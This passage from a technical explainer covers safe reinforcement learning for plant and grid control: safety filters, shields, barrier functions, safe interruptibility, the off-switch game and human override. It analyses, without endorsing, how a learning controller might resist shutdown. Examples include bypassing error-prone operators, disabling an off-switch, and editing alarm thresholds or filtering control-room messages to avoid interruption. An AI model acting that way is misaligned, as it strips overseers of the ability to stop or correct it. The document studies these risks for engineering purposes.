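Here a is the list of commands and g(s) lists how strongly each command affects the reading in the present state. A small neural network learns g from records. The layer then looks for the command closest to the proposed one that keeps the predicted reading at or below its limit C. If only one limit is at stake, the answer is

λ = max(0, (y + g · a − C) / (g · g))

a_safe = a − λ · g

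Suppose a cold aisle, the corridor that delivers cool air to the racks, is at 24.6°C with a limit of 25°C. Each one-point cut in fan speed adds 0.1°C. The controller proposes a 6-point cut, for which the predicted temperature is 24.6 + 0.6 = 25.2°C. This is 0.2°C over the limit, so λ = 0.2 / 0.1² = 20. The corrected cut is 6 − 20 × 0.1 = 4 points, which lowers the predicted temperature to 25°C.

When there are several commands, the layer makes the largest changes to those that most affect the predicted temperature. Suppose each one-point cut in pump speed adds 0.05°C, and the controller proposes to cut both the fans and the pumps by 4 points. The prediction is again 25.2°C, but now λ = 0.2 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 16. The fan cut shrinks by 1.6 points to 2.4, and the pump cut by 0.8 to 3.2. Which commands count as closest to the proposal depends on the units used, so the engineer has to choose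 the scales carefully.

Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks, running each ten times. In each task, a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. With the layer, the learner never broke a limit during training, and it learned faster because violations no longer cut its attempts short. They also tried penalizing violations instead, using six different safety margins, but with every margin a significant share of attempts still ended in a violation.

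The count of zero violations starts only after the safety layer's model has been trained. To train it, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode early if it crossed a boundary. A plant operator would have to use existing records instead, which may be less informative. When the random action stayed the same throughout each episode, the model predicted more accurately but the safety layer worked worse, so low prediction error is weak evidence that a safety layer will work. Luo and colleagues had similar trouble with their chiller records.

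The layer fails if its sensitivities are wrong. If a heavier load means each point of fan speed changes the temperature by 0.15°C, the "safe" cut of 4 points takes the aisle to 25.2°C. The layer also predicts only one step ahead, while water and metal keep warming after the command changes. Dalal and colleagues propose setting C below the true limit and keeping a conservative backup controller ready. The short formula also assumes only one limit matters at a time. If speeding up the fans to cool the aisle would overload their power supply, correcting for one limit may violate the other. A general optimization program can handle both limits if some command satisfies both.

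### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute their filter, called a shield, before training begins:

1. Write the limits in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows".
2. Describe the plant as a finite set of coarse states, with every response that it might show to each action.
3. Treat control as a game in which the plant always picks the worst response that the description allows. Find all the states from which the controller can stay within the limits forever.
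4. At each step, permit only those actions that keep the plant in such a state, however it responds.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1–2 litres flow in each second. Whether the valve is open or closed, 0–1 litres flow out each second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank before the valve could close.

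A rule that chillers may change state only once every two hours has the same structure on a longer timescale. A shield would have to block any command to switch a chiller off if the load could exceed the capacity of the remaining chillers at any time in the next two hours.

If the description covers everything the real plant can do, the shield keeps the plant within its limits at every step, during and after training, whichever learning algorithm proposes the actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield forbids an action only when some plant that fits the description could then break a limit. The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace forbidden actions after the learner has chosen them. If it replaces them, the learner may keep proposing dangerous actions indefinitely, because the shield always prevents the consequences. The shield therefore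 has to stay on after training, and staff who bypass it in an emergency expose the plant to a controller that may never have learned to avoid dangerous actions.

The shield's guarantee holds only if the description of the plant is correct. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any behaviour that contradicts the description counts as a win for the controller, because the shield has to work only in plants that match it. If a faulty valve lets in three litres a second, which the description rules out, the shield may then permit every action. A practical version should treat the contradiction as an alarm and hand control to the fallback controller.

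Building the description by hand requires detailed knowledge of the plant. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) learns the description from data instead. The shield then keeps the plant safe only once there is enough data for the description to be accurate, and the shield restricts which data the learner can collect.

### Control barrier functions

A different kind of filter suits quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature and flow. It relies on an invariant set, a region of states that the controller can always keep the plant inside once it is there. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to find one. Reachability analysis works backwards from the forbidden states to find the largest such region, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

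A control barrier function b(x) is cheaper. It is zero or positive inside the safe region and negative outside. In its simplest form, the filter allows a command only if

b(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · b(present state)

with α between 0 and 1. For the cold aisle, b could be 25 − T. At 24.6°C it equals 0.4, and with α = 0.5 it may fall no lower than 0.2 in one step. The aisle may therefore warm to 24.8°C, which limits the cut in fan speed to 2 points. The next step may take it only to 24.9°C, so the aisle approaches its limit ever more slowly. With α = 1, the rule permits the same 4 points as the safety layer.

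A valid barrier function also has to ensure that a permitted command always exists. In Lu and colleagues' example of two linked readings, the simple choice b = 1 − (first reading) fails because it allows the step from (½, 0) to (¼, 1), after which the first reading must exceed 1. The filter also needs to keep half the first reading plus the second, which equals the first reading at the next step, from exceeding 1. It would then cap the second reading at ⅞ instead of 1, and the first reading would reach exactly 1 at the following step. The controller can hold it there if it can bring the second reading down to ½ in one step.

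When the function is valid and the model is accurate, the limits hold at every step. Robust versions also allow for disturbances up to a stated size. But finding a valid function for a nonlinear plant is difficult. The function found usually covers only part of the safe region, so the filter also blocks some harmless commands. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the function from data, repeating the learning until the function passes a validity check. The guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence.

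### Predictive filters

A predictive safety filter does not compute the safe region in advance. It allows a command only if a safe way back would still exist afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one that works as follows:

1. Search for a plan of N steps that stays within all limits and ends in a small region already known to be safe. Its first command should be as close as possible to the one that the learning controller proposes.
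2. If such a plan exists, send its first command. When the proposed command is safe, the two are identical.
3. If no plan exists, follow the rest of the last plan that worked.
4. When that plan runs out, the plant is in the safe region, and a simple trusted controller keeps it there.

In a chiller plant, the safe region could be steady operation under the fallback rules. Suppose the controller proposes stopping the second of two chillers. The chilled water, which must not exceed 11°C, would then warm by 0.2°C a minute. The next decision comes after five minutes, and a stopped chiller needs 12 minutes to deliver cold water again, so the water would warm for at least 17 minutes, or by 3.4°C. Water at 7°C would reach 10.4°C, so the filter would allow the stop, but water at 8°C would reach 11.4°C, so the filter would block it. A filter that checked only one step ahead would allow the stop even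 at 8°C, because the water would reach only 9°C in five minutes.

This check comes closest to the working test of irreversibility, because it determines whether the plant can undo an action before harm occurs. It works only if the plan extends far enough ahead to include the slowest recovery.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's full version allows for an uncertain model. The range of possible outcomes widens with each predicted step, and the filter tightens the limits to match. This gives a stated probability that the limits hold at all steps together. They illustrated the method with a simulated pendulum. Wabersich and Zeilinger later warned, in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They added a second calculation with relaxed limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original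 filter works.

The filter must solve an optimization problem at every decision. Five minutes is normally plenty of time, although on-off choices for many machines make the problem harder to solve.

None of these filters depends on how the controller arrives at its commands. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that theirs could also overrule a human driver. This independence is an advantage if a more capable controller later replaces the original, because the filter works even if nobody understands the new controller. But a controller that is better at saving energy will probably run the plant closer to its limits, where small errors in the filter's model matter most.

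### Certifying a finished policy

Engineers can also try to prove that a trained controller is safe without a filter. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues tried this in a simulation of eight small houses in Morocco (*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, 2026). Every ten minutes, the controller chose heating and cooling setpoints meant to keep every house between 20 and 26°C.

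They simulated a year of operation and recorded each state and the temperatures that followed it. The proof extends these records to nearby states that never occurred. It uses Lipschitz constants, which cap how much an output can change for a given change in an input. If every possible state is close enough to a recorded one, the temperatures that follow it can differ from the recorded ones by at most a buffer r:

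r = 0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997°C

The terms cover differences in room temperature, in other conditions such as weather and occupancy, in the controller's response, and in disturbances. Half the comfort band is 3°C, so the certificate has a margin of 3 − 0.997 = 2.003°C, which is how much the buffer could grow before the proof became impossible. This does not mean that the rooms stayed 2°C away from their limits.

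The data do not fully support the certificate. The proof requires every recorded temperature to lie at least r inside the band, between about 21 and 25°C, but Ziadi and colleagues report only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26°C. They measured how densely the records cover the possible states by finding the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour and taking the largest. This measure misses gaps between groups of similar records. If the records contained only 10°C days and 35°C days, every record could have a close neighbour even though none came near a 20°C day. The Lipschitz constants for the building are estimated from the steepest responses in the data, and the real building may respond more steeply.

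The certified policy also differs from the one that produced the paper's main comfort result. The earlier policy broke the comfort limits in 15.4% of steps, compared with 46.6% for a rule-based controller. For the certificate, Ziadi and colleagues retrained it with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort, because policies that prioritized energy savings more were harder to certify.

### Screening in a digital twin

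When a command can't be proven safe, an operator can simulate it before sending it. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-centre cooling system built around a digital twin, a simulation updated with live sensor data to match the real plant. The researchers train many control policies in the twin and store them. During operation, several of these policies propose commands, and the twin predicts the result of each. The system replaces unsafe commands with the nearest safe ones and selects the best candidate. An engineer can then approve it, change it or choose a conservative strategy instead.

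The twin matched a real data centre's records closely, with average errors between 0.5% and 2.9% on six quantities. The best policy used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and kept temperature and humidity within their contractual limits throughout. But these results come from the twin, not from live control of the data centre. Zhang and colleagues used the same simulation to train the policies, screen them and score the best one, so an error in it could go undetected at all three stages. The close match to past records is limited reassurance because, as they note, records from rule-based control cover few operating conditions. A new policy may well take the plant outside those conditions.

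The engineer could catch some of these mistakes by approving each decision, but at one decision every five minutes, that would require 288 approvals a day. Luo and colleagues automatically checked for unfamiliar conditions, discarding candidate actions when an ensemble of models was too uncertain about them.

### Which methods enforce a limit

Su and colleagues sort methods by whether they can enforce hard limits or only encourage compliance. The categories do not include control barrier functions and predictive filters used during operation, but these would belong with the methods that can enforce hard limits when their assumptions hold.

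| Method | Kind of limit | Suggested use on power grids |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian relaxation | Soft | Economic dispatch, energy management |
| Logarithmic penalty in training | Soft | Frequency stability, optimal power flow |
| Gaussian process (a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty) | Soft or probabilistic | Uncertain renewable output and demand |
| Robust training against worst-case disturbances | Soft or probabilistic, unless it includes explicit hard limits | Extreme weather |
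| Projection of the policy or action onto a known safe set | Hard | Cases with detailed knowledge of the system |
| Lyapunov function (an energy-like measure that must keep falling) | Hard | Voltage and frequency regulation |
| Shield | Hard | Battery charging and discharging |
| Safety layer | Hard | Voltage control |

Su and colleagues classify the logarithmic penalty as soft, yet recommend it for applications with strict safety requirements. That advice is hard to accept for a limit whose violation could start a blackout.

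Even "hard" limits can be violated. Su and colleagues concede that a safety layer based on a linear approximation, like Dalal and colleagues' original, may not satisfy its limits strictly. Shields and projection can also allow brief violations when the real system differs from the model. Su and colleagues advise operators to add outside verification, a fallback and conservative margins. Google's data-centre controller, for example, had its commands checked in two places.

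### The model and the list of limits

A hard method therefore enforces its limits only within its model of the system, and it assumes that the sensor readings are correct. If a sensor in the cold aisle sticks at 24°C, the safety layer will keep approving fan cuts while the aisle overheats, even though its calculations are correct. Hardwired protection with its own sensor would avoid this mistake, but a second filter that uses the same sensor and model would repeat it.

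Even with a perfect model, a filter protects only the quantities that engineers and facility managers list, and it cannot identify any they have left out. Ziadi and colleagues' certificate covers air temperature, so a policy that wore out the compressors by constantly switching them could still satisfy it. At Microsoft's data centres in Sydney, a filter that monitored only the air in the halls could have let the water get too hot for the chillers to restart while every listed limit still held.

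## Interrupting a controller that learns

A safety filter cannot protect quantities that nobody listed, so staff also need a way to take control themselves. Interrupting an ordinary program affects only the plant, but interrupting a learning controller can also change how it behaves afterwards, because it learns from the overrides and they can distort its estimates of what its own commands achieve. A controller that can predict and influence interruptions may also earn more reward by preventing them.

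### How overrides distort learning

Suppose that on hot days a cooling controller can run a plant in lean mode, with one chiller, or standard mode, with two. Its reward is the energy saved compared with the old rules. Lean mode saves 4 units before 2 p.m. and another 6 afterwards, while standard mode saves 7 over the whole day. This summer, contractors are working beside the chillers, so staff do not want to depend on just one. If the plant is in lean mode at 2 p.m. on a hot day, they take over and run all the chillers at full capacity, which uses 4 units more than the old rules would.

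A lean day now scores 4 − 4 = 0 instead of 10. A controller that learns from these totals will switch to standard mode, and it may stay there long after the contractors have left, because it will rarely try lean mode.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, staff shut the robot down and carry it in, so it learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and that the interruptions have nothing to do with the task. If staff instead override lean mode because it is dangerous, the engineers should change the limits or the reward.

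In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with an interruption policy, such as running every chiller. A signal I equals 1 when someone presses the button and 0 otherwise. At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ · I and otherwise follows π. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any signal and interruption policy, there is some schedule of θ rising to 1 under which π still comes to choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again.

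Whether a learner meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that both keep a table Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the old estimate towards a new target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over all possible next actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action actually taken

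With γ = 1, Q-learning's target for choosing lean mode in the morning is 4 + 6 = 10, because it uses the best afternoon action even on days when staff took a different one. Sarsa's target on those days is 4 − 4 = 0, because it uses the action staff took. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, replaces the override in the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, which brings the estimate back towards 10.

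Q-learning keeps this advantage only if the log records what the plant actually did. If the log records "lean" for an afternoon when every chiller was running, Q-learning will learn that lean afternoons waste energy. This could easily happen in a plant like Luo and colleagues', where the building management system could alter commands before they reached the machines. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, similarly notes that Q-learning is unaffected by interruptions that override its action, as opposed to ones that force it to stay where it is. It adds that policy-gradient methods, another common family, are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

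### A button that must sometimes fail

Q-learning can find the 6 units only if some lean afternoons pass without an override, so θ has to start below 1. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that this prevents constant interruption early on, and that θ then rises to 1 because people want the agents to respond to interruptions.

But θ is the probability that the agent obeys a button press, so the agent sometimes ignores one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule θ = 1 − c/√n is sufficient, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore one press in ten after 100 hot afternoons. They also prove that θ = 1 − c/log t is sufficient, where t counts time steps. With c = 1 and five-minute steps, the agent would ignore about one press in twelve after a year.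 A smaller c means fewer ignored presses but slower learning. In both schedules, the agent's random exploration must decrease at a matching rate.

A plant's stop button should work every time. If it does, the theorem no longer applies, and the controller may never learn how much energy it could save by running the plant leaner in the afternoon. This wastes some energy, but engineers can supply the missing information with a simulation or a supervised trial.

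Like ordinary exploration guarantees, the proof for Q-learning relies on ergodicity, so the theorem covers only environments without irreversible consequences. Yet Orseau and Armstrong suggest using interruptions to stop a robot whose behaviour may have such consequences.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is indifferent to interruption has no reason to disable its off-switch or to keep it working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions that would give an agent a reason to keep the switch working.

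In their game, a robot is considering an action without knowing its value to a person, U. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is stopping a chiller, and the robot assigns a 60% probability to U being 10 and a 40% probability to U being −10.

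- Act at once: 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Propose and wait for someone who always judges correctly: 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6.

Suppose a robot's goal is to produce value for a person who can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never loses by letting the person decide before it acts, if the person is perfectly rational, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Such a person blocks the action only when it is harmful, so being switched off gives the robot useful information about what the person wants. The result fails if the robot treats the switch as a random event, because a random shutdown carries no information about the action's value to the person.

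People make mistakes, however. In the chiller example, the robot does better by waiting only if the person misjudges fewer than 40% of cases, which is how often the robot would itself be wrong. A robot that is 95% sure would bypass anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how well the person tells good actions from bad. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has a reason to wait if it is uncertain and the person is discerning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this reason can disappear, and they think it sometimes should. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an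 off-switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the bell-shaped belief and the formula for human error are typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

A more serious objection is that the robot's reason to wait disappears as σ approaches zero. A robot that has learned all it can about what people want may be confident but wrong because its designers gave it a bad starting model. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that if the robot has other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. The original game also assumes that the person can judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players with incomplete information.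 For example, an operator with sound judgement may block a good action because they lack a vibration reading that the controller has.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, as a supervisory controller for a large plant does.

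### A controller with a 15-minute horizon

This game does not describe most plant controllers. The reward in Luo and colleagues' system is a fixed formula for energy use, and the controller has no uncertainty about it. Under the game's assumptions, such a controller would bypass any operator who ever made a mistake, if it had a command for doing so. Luo and colleagues' controller has no such command, because its setpoints and on-off commands cannot operate the switch that staff use to disable it.

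A controller could still reduce interruptions indirectly, because staff are more likely to step in when a building gets warm. It could keep the building cool, or keep readings just below the level that triggers an alarm. But it would first have to learn that warmth makes interruptions more likely, and the reward would have to arrive within its 15-minute horizon. In the hot-afternoon example, the controller chooses lean mode in the morning and staff take over at 2 p.m. A controller that looks 15 minutes ahead would keep choosing lean mode every morning, however often staff took over.

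A short horizon gives less protection against distorted learning. With five-minute decisions, each override affects the measured results of about three earlier commands. Engineers could delete those records, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. If staff take over every hot afternoon and the controller learns only from periods when it was in charge, as Luo and colleagues' controller eventually did, it will have no records of hot afternoons. A check that rejects actions with uncertain outcomes would then keep it from trying much on the next hot afternoon, so it would remain least competent in the conditions that lead staff to take over.

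So for the narrow supervisory controllers now in use, gaps in the data are the more likely problem, and resistance to shutdown is very unlikely. This would change for a controller that minimized energy costs over a month and could edit alarm thresholds or decide which messages reach the control room. It would have a way to prevent interruptions and enough time to benefit from doing so.

### The people at the switch

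The theory assumes someone will press the button at the right moment. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why automation makes that harder. Designers automate the parts of the job they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when something unusual happens. The operator then needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. A formerly expert operator may make the process oscillate around its target and be unable to tell whether the plant or their own lack of practice is the cause.

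Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state, and those at manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. In the power cut that Lin and colleagues simulated, someone called to the control room would have had to act with almost no knowledge of the system's current state.

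Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump is slowly failing and the controller keeps raising its speed, the water temperature looks normal until the pump can go no faster. Bainbridge therefore recommends that the automation itself monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements.

Bainbridge's argument rests on earlier studies, many of pilots and process operators. Newer experiments have tested parts of it. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the others, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict. In both groups, the automation missed six of the 30 conflicts.

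Participants with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it missed, though they did not fix significantly fewer of them. A 12-second delay hardly matters in a building that warms over an hour, but it could matter a great deal on a power grid, which may collapse in seconds. Failures were also far more frequent in the study than they would be in a good plant. An operator who sees two failures a year is probably less alert than one who sees two every half hour.

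Participants were also 1.75 times less likely to fix a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. Bainbridge quotes an older finding that people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. People may therefore intervene most when they are least able to catch the computer's mistakes.

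*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) is a study closer to plant control. It recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant in which equipment or automatic controls failed, and analysed data from 87 of them. One group had a decision-support tool that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), which covers the same experiment's design, describes the tool as a combination of a probabilistic fault model and reinforcement learning.

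In the two simpler scenarios, participants with the tool switched from automatic to manual control significantly sooner and recovered the plant faster than those who had only prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, where a failed temperature control set off a flood of alarms, the tool had no significant effect on the time to switch or on the error rate. Ranking the alarms by priority reduced errors there (p = 0.034), but this was one of about 30 comparisons between the same two groups, and one or two would be expected to reach that level by chance.

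Good advice can also make people check less. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied how pilots decide where to divert a flight. Pilots were six times as likely to choose an airport without considering its traffic when they were shown an AI recommendation. The confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Evidence on skill loss is thinner. Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023) reports an interview with Dave Strobhar, whose Center for Operator Performance commissioned an experiment at Lamar University. Engineering students trained for about three weeks to run a simulated distillation column, and then advanced process control took over much of the work. After one week without practice, they had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to 30%,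 where it stayed for the rest of the experiment, up to six weeks. Strobhar expects experienced operators to follow the same pattern at a higher level, but a skill learned in three weeks may fade faster than one built over twenty years, and the interview does not include the number of students who took part.

Some plants turn the advanced control off for a week at a time to keep operators in practice. Strobhar considers this expensive and suggests that an hour per shift might work better, although nobody has tested it. Bainbridge proposed much the same in 1983, with simulators as the alternative. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting deliberate mistakes in an AI system's output to see whether staff notice them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Griffiths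 and colleagues' results give that warning some support, because participants caught more failures when their trust was above their own average. Running the drills on a simulator would avoid this problem and keep planted errors away from real chillers.

### What makes an override usable

An override prevents harm only if staff notice the problem early enough. In the chiller plant from the discussion of predictive filters, the water warms by 0.2°C a minute after one chiller stops, the limit is 11°C and a restart takes 12 minutes. Water that starts at 7°C reaches the limit in 20 minutes, so staff have eight minutes to act. An alarm at 9°C would come too late, because the water would reach 11°C in ten minutes, before the chiller could restart. To give staff five minutes, the alarm has to sound at 7.6°C. That is so close to normal operation that false alarms may be frequent, and staff may start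 to ignore them. If no alarm level gives people enough time, the protection has to be automatic. Bainbridge adds that if reliable automatic protection is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

Staff also need the authority to act without asking first. None of these experiments tested this, because their participants knew that intervening was their job. A night-shift operator who switches off a controller that saves money may have to justify the decision in the morning, and if nothing went wrong, there may be no proof that it was necessary. Operators can also override too readily. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless a manager was present. Managers can reduce both problems by agreeing in advance on the conditions for an override and by not penalizing reasonable false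 alarms.

The fallback controller then has to work with the plant as it is now. Rules that nobody has used for two years may refer to a pump that has since been replaced, and only regular use will reveal this. A fallback also needs a safe state to move the plant to. For chemical plants, *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) describes "safe parking", in which the control system moves a disturbed process to an intermediate safe operating point instead of shutting it down. Such methods rely on models of faults that engineers specified beforehand, so operators still have to diagnose new or combined faults themselves. Strobhar says some batch plants have become so complex that their owners accept that nobody can run them manually. Switching off the automation at those plants means stopping production.

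A good fallback can still cause damage in its first minute. Suppose a learning controller has replaced a PID loop and held the air at 14°C for an hour, while the old loop kept calculating in the background with a target of 13°C. The loop's integral term has added up an error of 1°C over 3,600 seconds. With a gain of 0.05 percentage points of valve opening per degree-second, that term alone works out to an opening of 180%, so at handover the valve suddenly opens fully and may send a pressure surge through the pipes. Engineers prevent this by continuously resetting the idle loop so that its output matches the valve's actual position. A supervisory controller leaves the local loops running, but their setpoints can still jump at handover, so the fallback should change them gradually.

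Protective rules can also delay the fallback controller. If the learning controller stopped a chiller ten minutes before the handover, a limit of one on-off change in two hours would prevent the fallback from restarting it for another 110 minutes. Either the fallback needs an exemption from the limit, or the learning controller must always leave enough chillers available.

A safely interruptible controller will not prepare for an interruption by itself, because it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to design an agent that prepares for a scheduled interruption without resisting it. Engineers can give the job of preparing to the safety filter, which would block any command that takes the plant to a state the fallback could not handle.

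## Experiments in simulated power grids and industrial plants

One wrong switching action on a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to cities, can black out a region, and no fallback controller can quickly reverse the blackout. Researchers have therefore trained nearly all their grid controllers in simulators. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) treats trial and error on the physical network as impossible during training. Su and colleagues found that learning on real equipment is rare in power systems and happens mainly in low-risk settings such as buildings.

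A recent result shows the harm such experiments could do on a real grid. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) compared several learning agents on a small simulated grid. A standard deep Q-learning agent kept the power on for 89 five-minute steps on average, or about seven hours, while an agent that took no action kept it on for 847 steps, almost three days.

### How an overload spreads

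Grid operators have to match generation to consumption, hold voltage within a safe range and keep every line within its thermal limit. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that a line carrying too much power overheats and can sag dangerously close to the ground. Operators or automatic protection disconnect the line before that happens, and its power shifts to the remaining lines.

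Suppose three identical power lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW to a city, or 80 MW each. If a storm takes one out, the other two will carry 120 MW each, and unless someone reduces their load, they will trip too and the city will lose power. Grid operators normally follow the N-1 rule, under which the grid must survive the loss of any single component. Here, that rule would cap the total at 200 MW.

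Operators can relieve an overloaded line by redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more. They can also reroute power by changing the grid's topology, the pattern of its connections. They might switch a line on or off, or split a substation by moving some of its lines to a second busbar (a metal bar that joins everything attached to it). Changing the topology costs almost nothing, but the number of options grows very fast with the size of the grid. A grid with 14 substations has 405 possible single actions, and one with 36 has about 65,000.

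Restarting a grid after a total blackout is slow because many power stations need outside electricity to start. Engineers can bring in power from a neighbouring grid or use the few stations that can start without an outside supply (a "black start"). They build up small islands of generation and demand and then join them together. An island can collapse again if its generation and demand get out of balance.

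### The rules of Grid2Op

In 2019, the French grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Nearly all of them used Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. At each five-minute step, the agent receives the flow on every line, the production and consumption at every point, and the current topology. It can reconfigure one substation and switch one line. Later rounds also let it adjust generators and batteries.

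The simulator calculates the new flows and disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long, typically 15 minutes. The agent then has to wait hours before reconnecting it. After changing a substation or line, the agent has to wait about 15 minutes before changing the same one again. The episode ends when part of the demand loses its supply.

The cooldown makes some mistakes irreversible in practice. If an agent overloads a line by reconfiguring a substation, the line may trip before the agent is allowed to reverse the change, so the agent has to find a remedy elsewhere on the grid.

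A simulator can also produce severe emergencies on demand, and repeat them more often and more exactly than a real grid could. From the second round of 2020, an automated "opponent" disconnected heavily loaded lines at unpredictable times. In 2021 it did so about once a day, for two to eight hours at a time, and every competitor's agent faced the same attack times.

### What won the competitions

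This summary of the rounds draws mainly on van der Sar and colleagues' survey.

| Round | What was new | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations, topology changes only | Two joint winners: deep Q-learning that began by imitating good actions, and an actor-critic method (one network chooses actions and another evaluates them) |
| Early 2020 | 36 substations, planned maintenance | Actor-critic learning, with a fixed rule for reconnecting lines |
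| Late 2020 | An opponent on one track; 118 substations and a varying share of renewables on the other | A neural network trained by evolutionary search |
| 2021 | Alarms to a human operator | Learned modules combined with simulation and rules |
| 2022 | About 40% renewable energy, batteries | Tree search based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games |
| 2023 | The 2022 task repeated | A policy-gradient agent combined with conventional optimization |

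*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the late-2020 round of the competition, which attracted over 300 participants. Each agent ran the grid in 24 week-long scenarios. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that did nothing, and 80 for finishing the week. It could earn up to 20 more points by also cutting operating costs, but no agent earned any.

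A team with no background in power systems, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, won both tracks with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. On the track with the opponent, every agent failed to finish the same nine of the 24 scenarios, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. On the other track, the seven scenarios that no agent finished all had a high share of renewables, either 27% or 32%. The 32% share was just outside the 10–30% range the agents had trained on.

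Learning added less than the list of winners suggests. The runner-up on the renewables track used no learning and scored 49.32 by simulating a fixed list of 200 actions and choosing among them. In 2022, agents without reinforcement learning also took second and third place. The second-placed team had also tried learning agents but could not get better results from them.

### Acting only under stress

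Despite their different algorithms, most of the successful agents work in much the same way:

1. If every line is below a threshold, such as 98% of its limit, leave the grid alone or carry out routine steps such as reconnecting a line.
2. If a line is above the threshold, use a trained network or a stored list to propose a set of actions.
3. Simulate the proposed actions on the current state of the grid.
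4. Carry out the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load.
5. If no change of topology is enough, adjust the generators.

All of the top ten teams on both tracks in late 2020 simulated actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues wrote that the teams with learning agents "did not totally trust RL only decisions".

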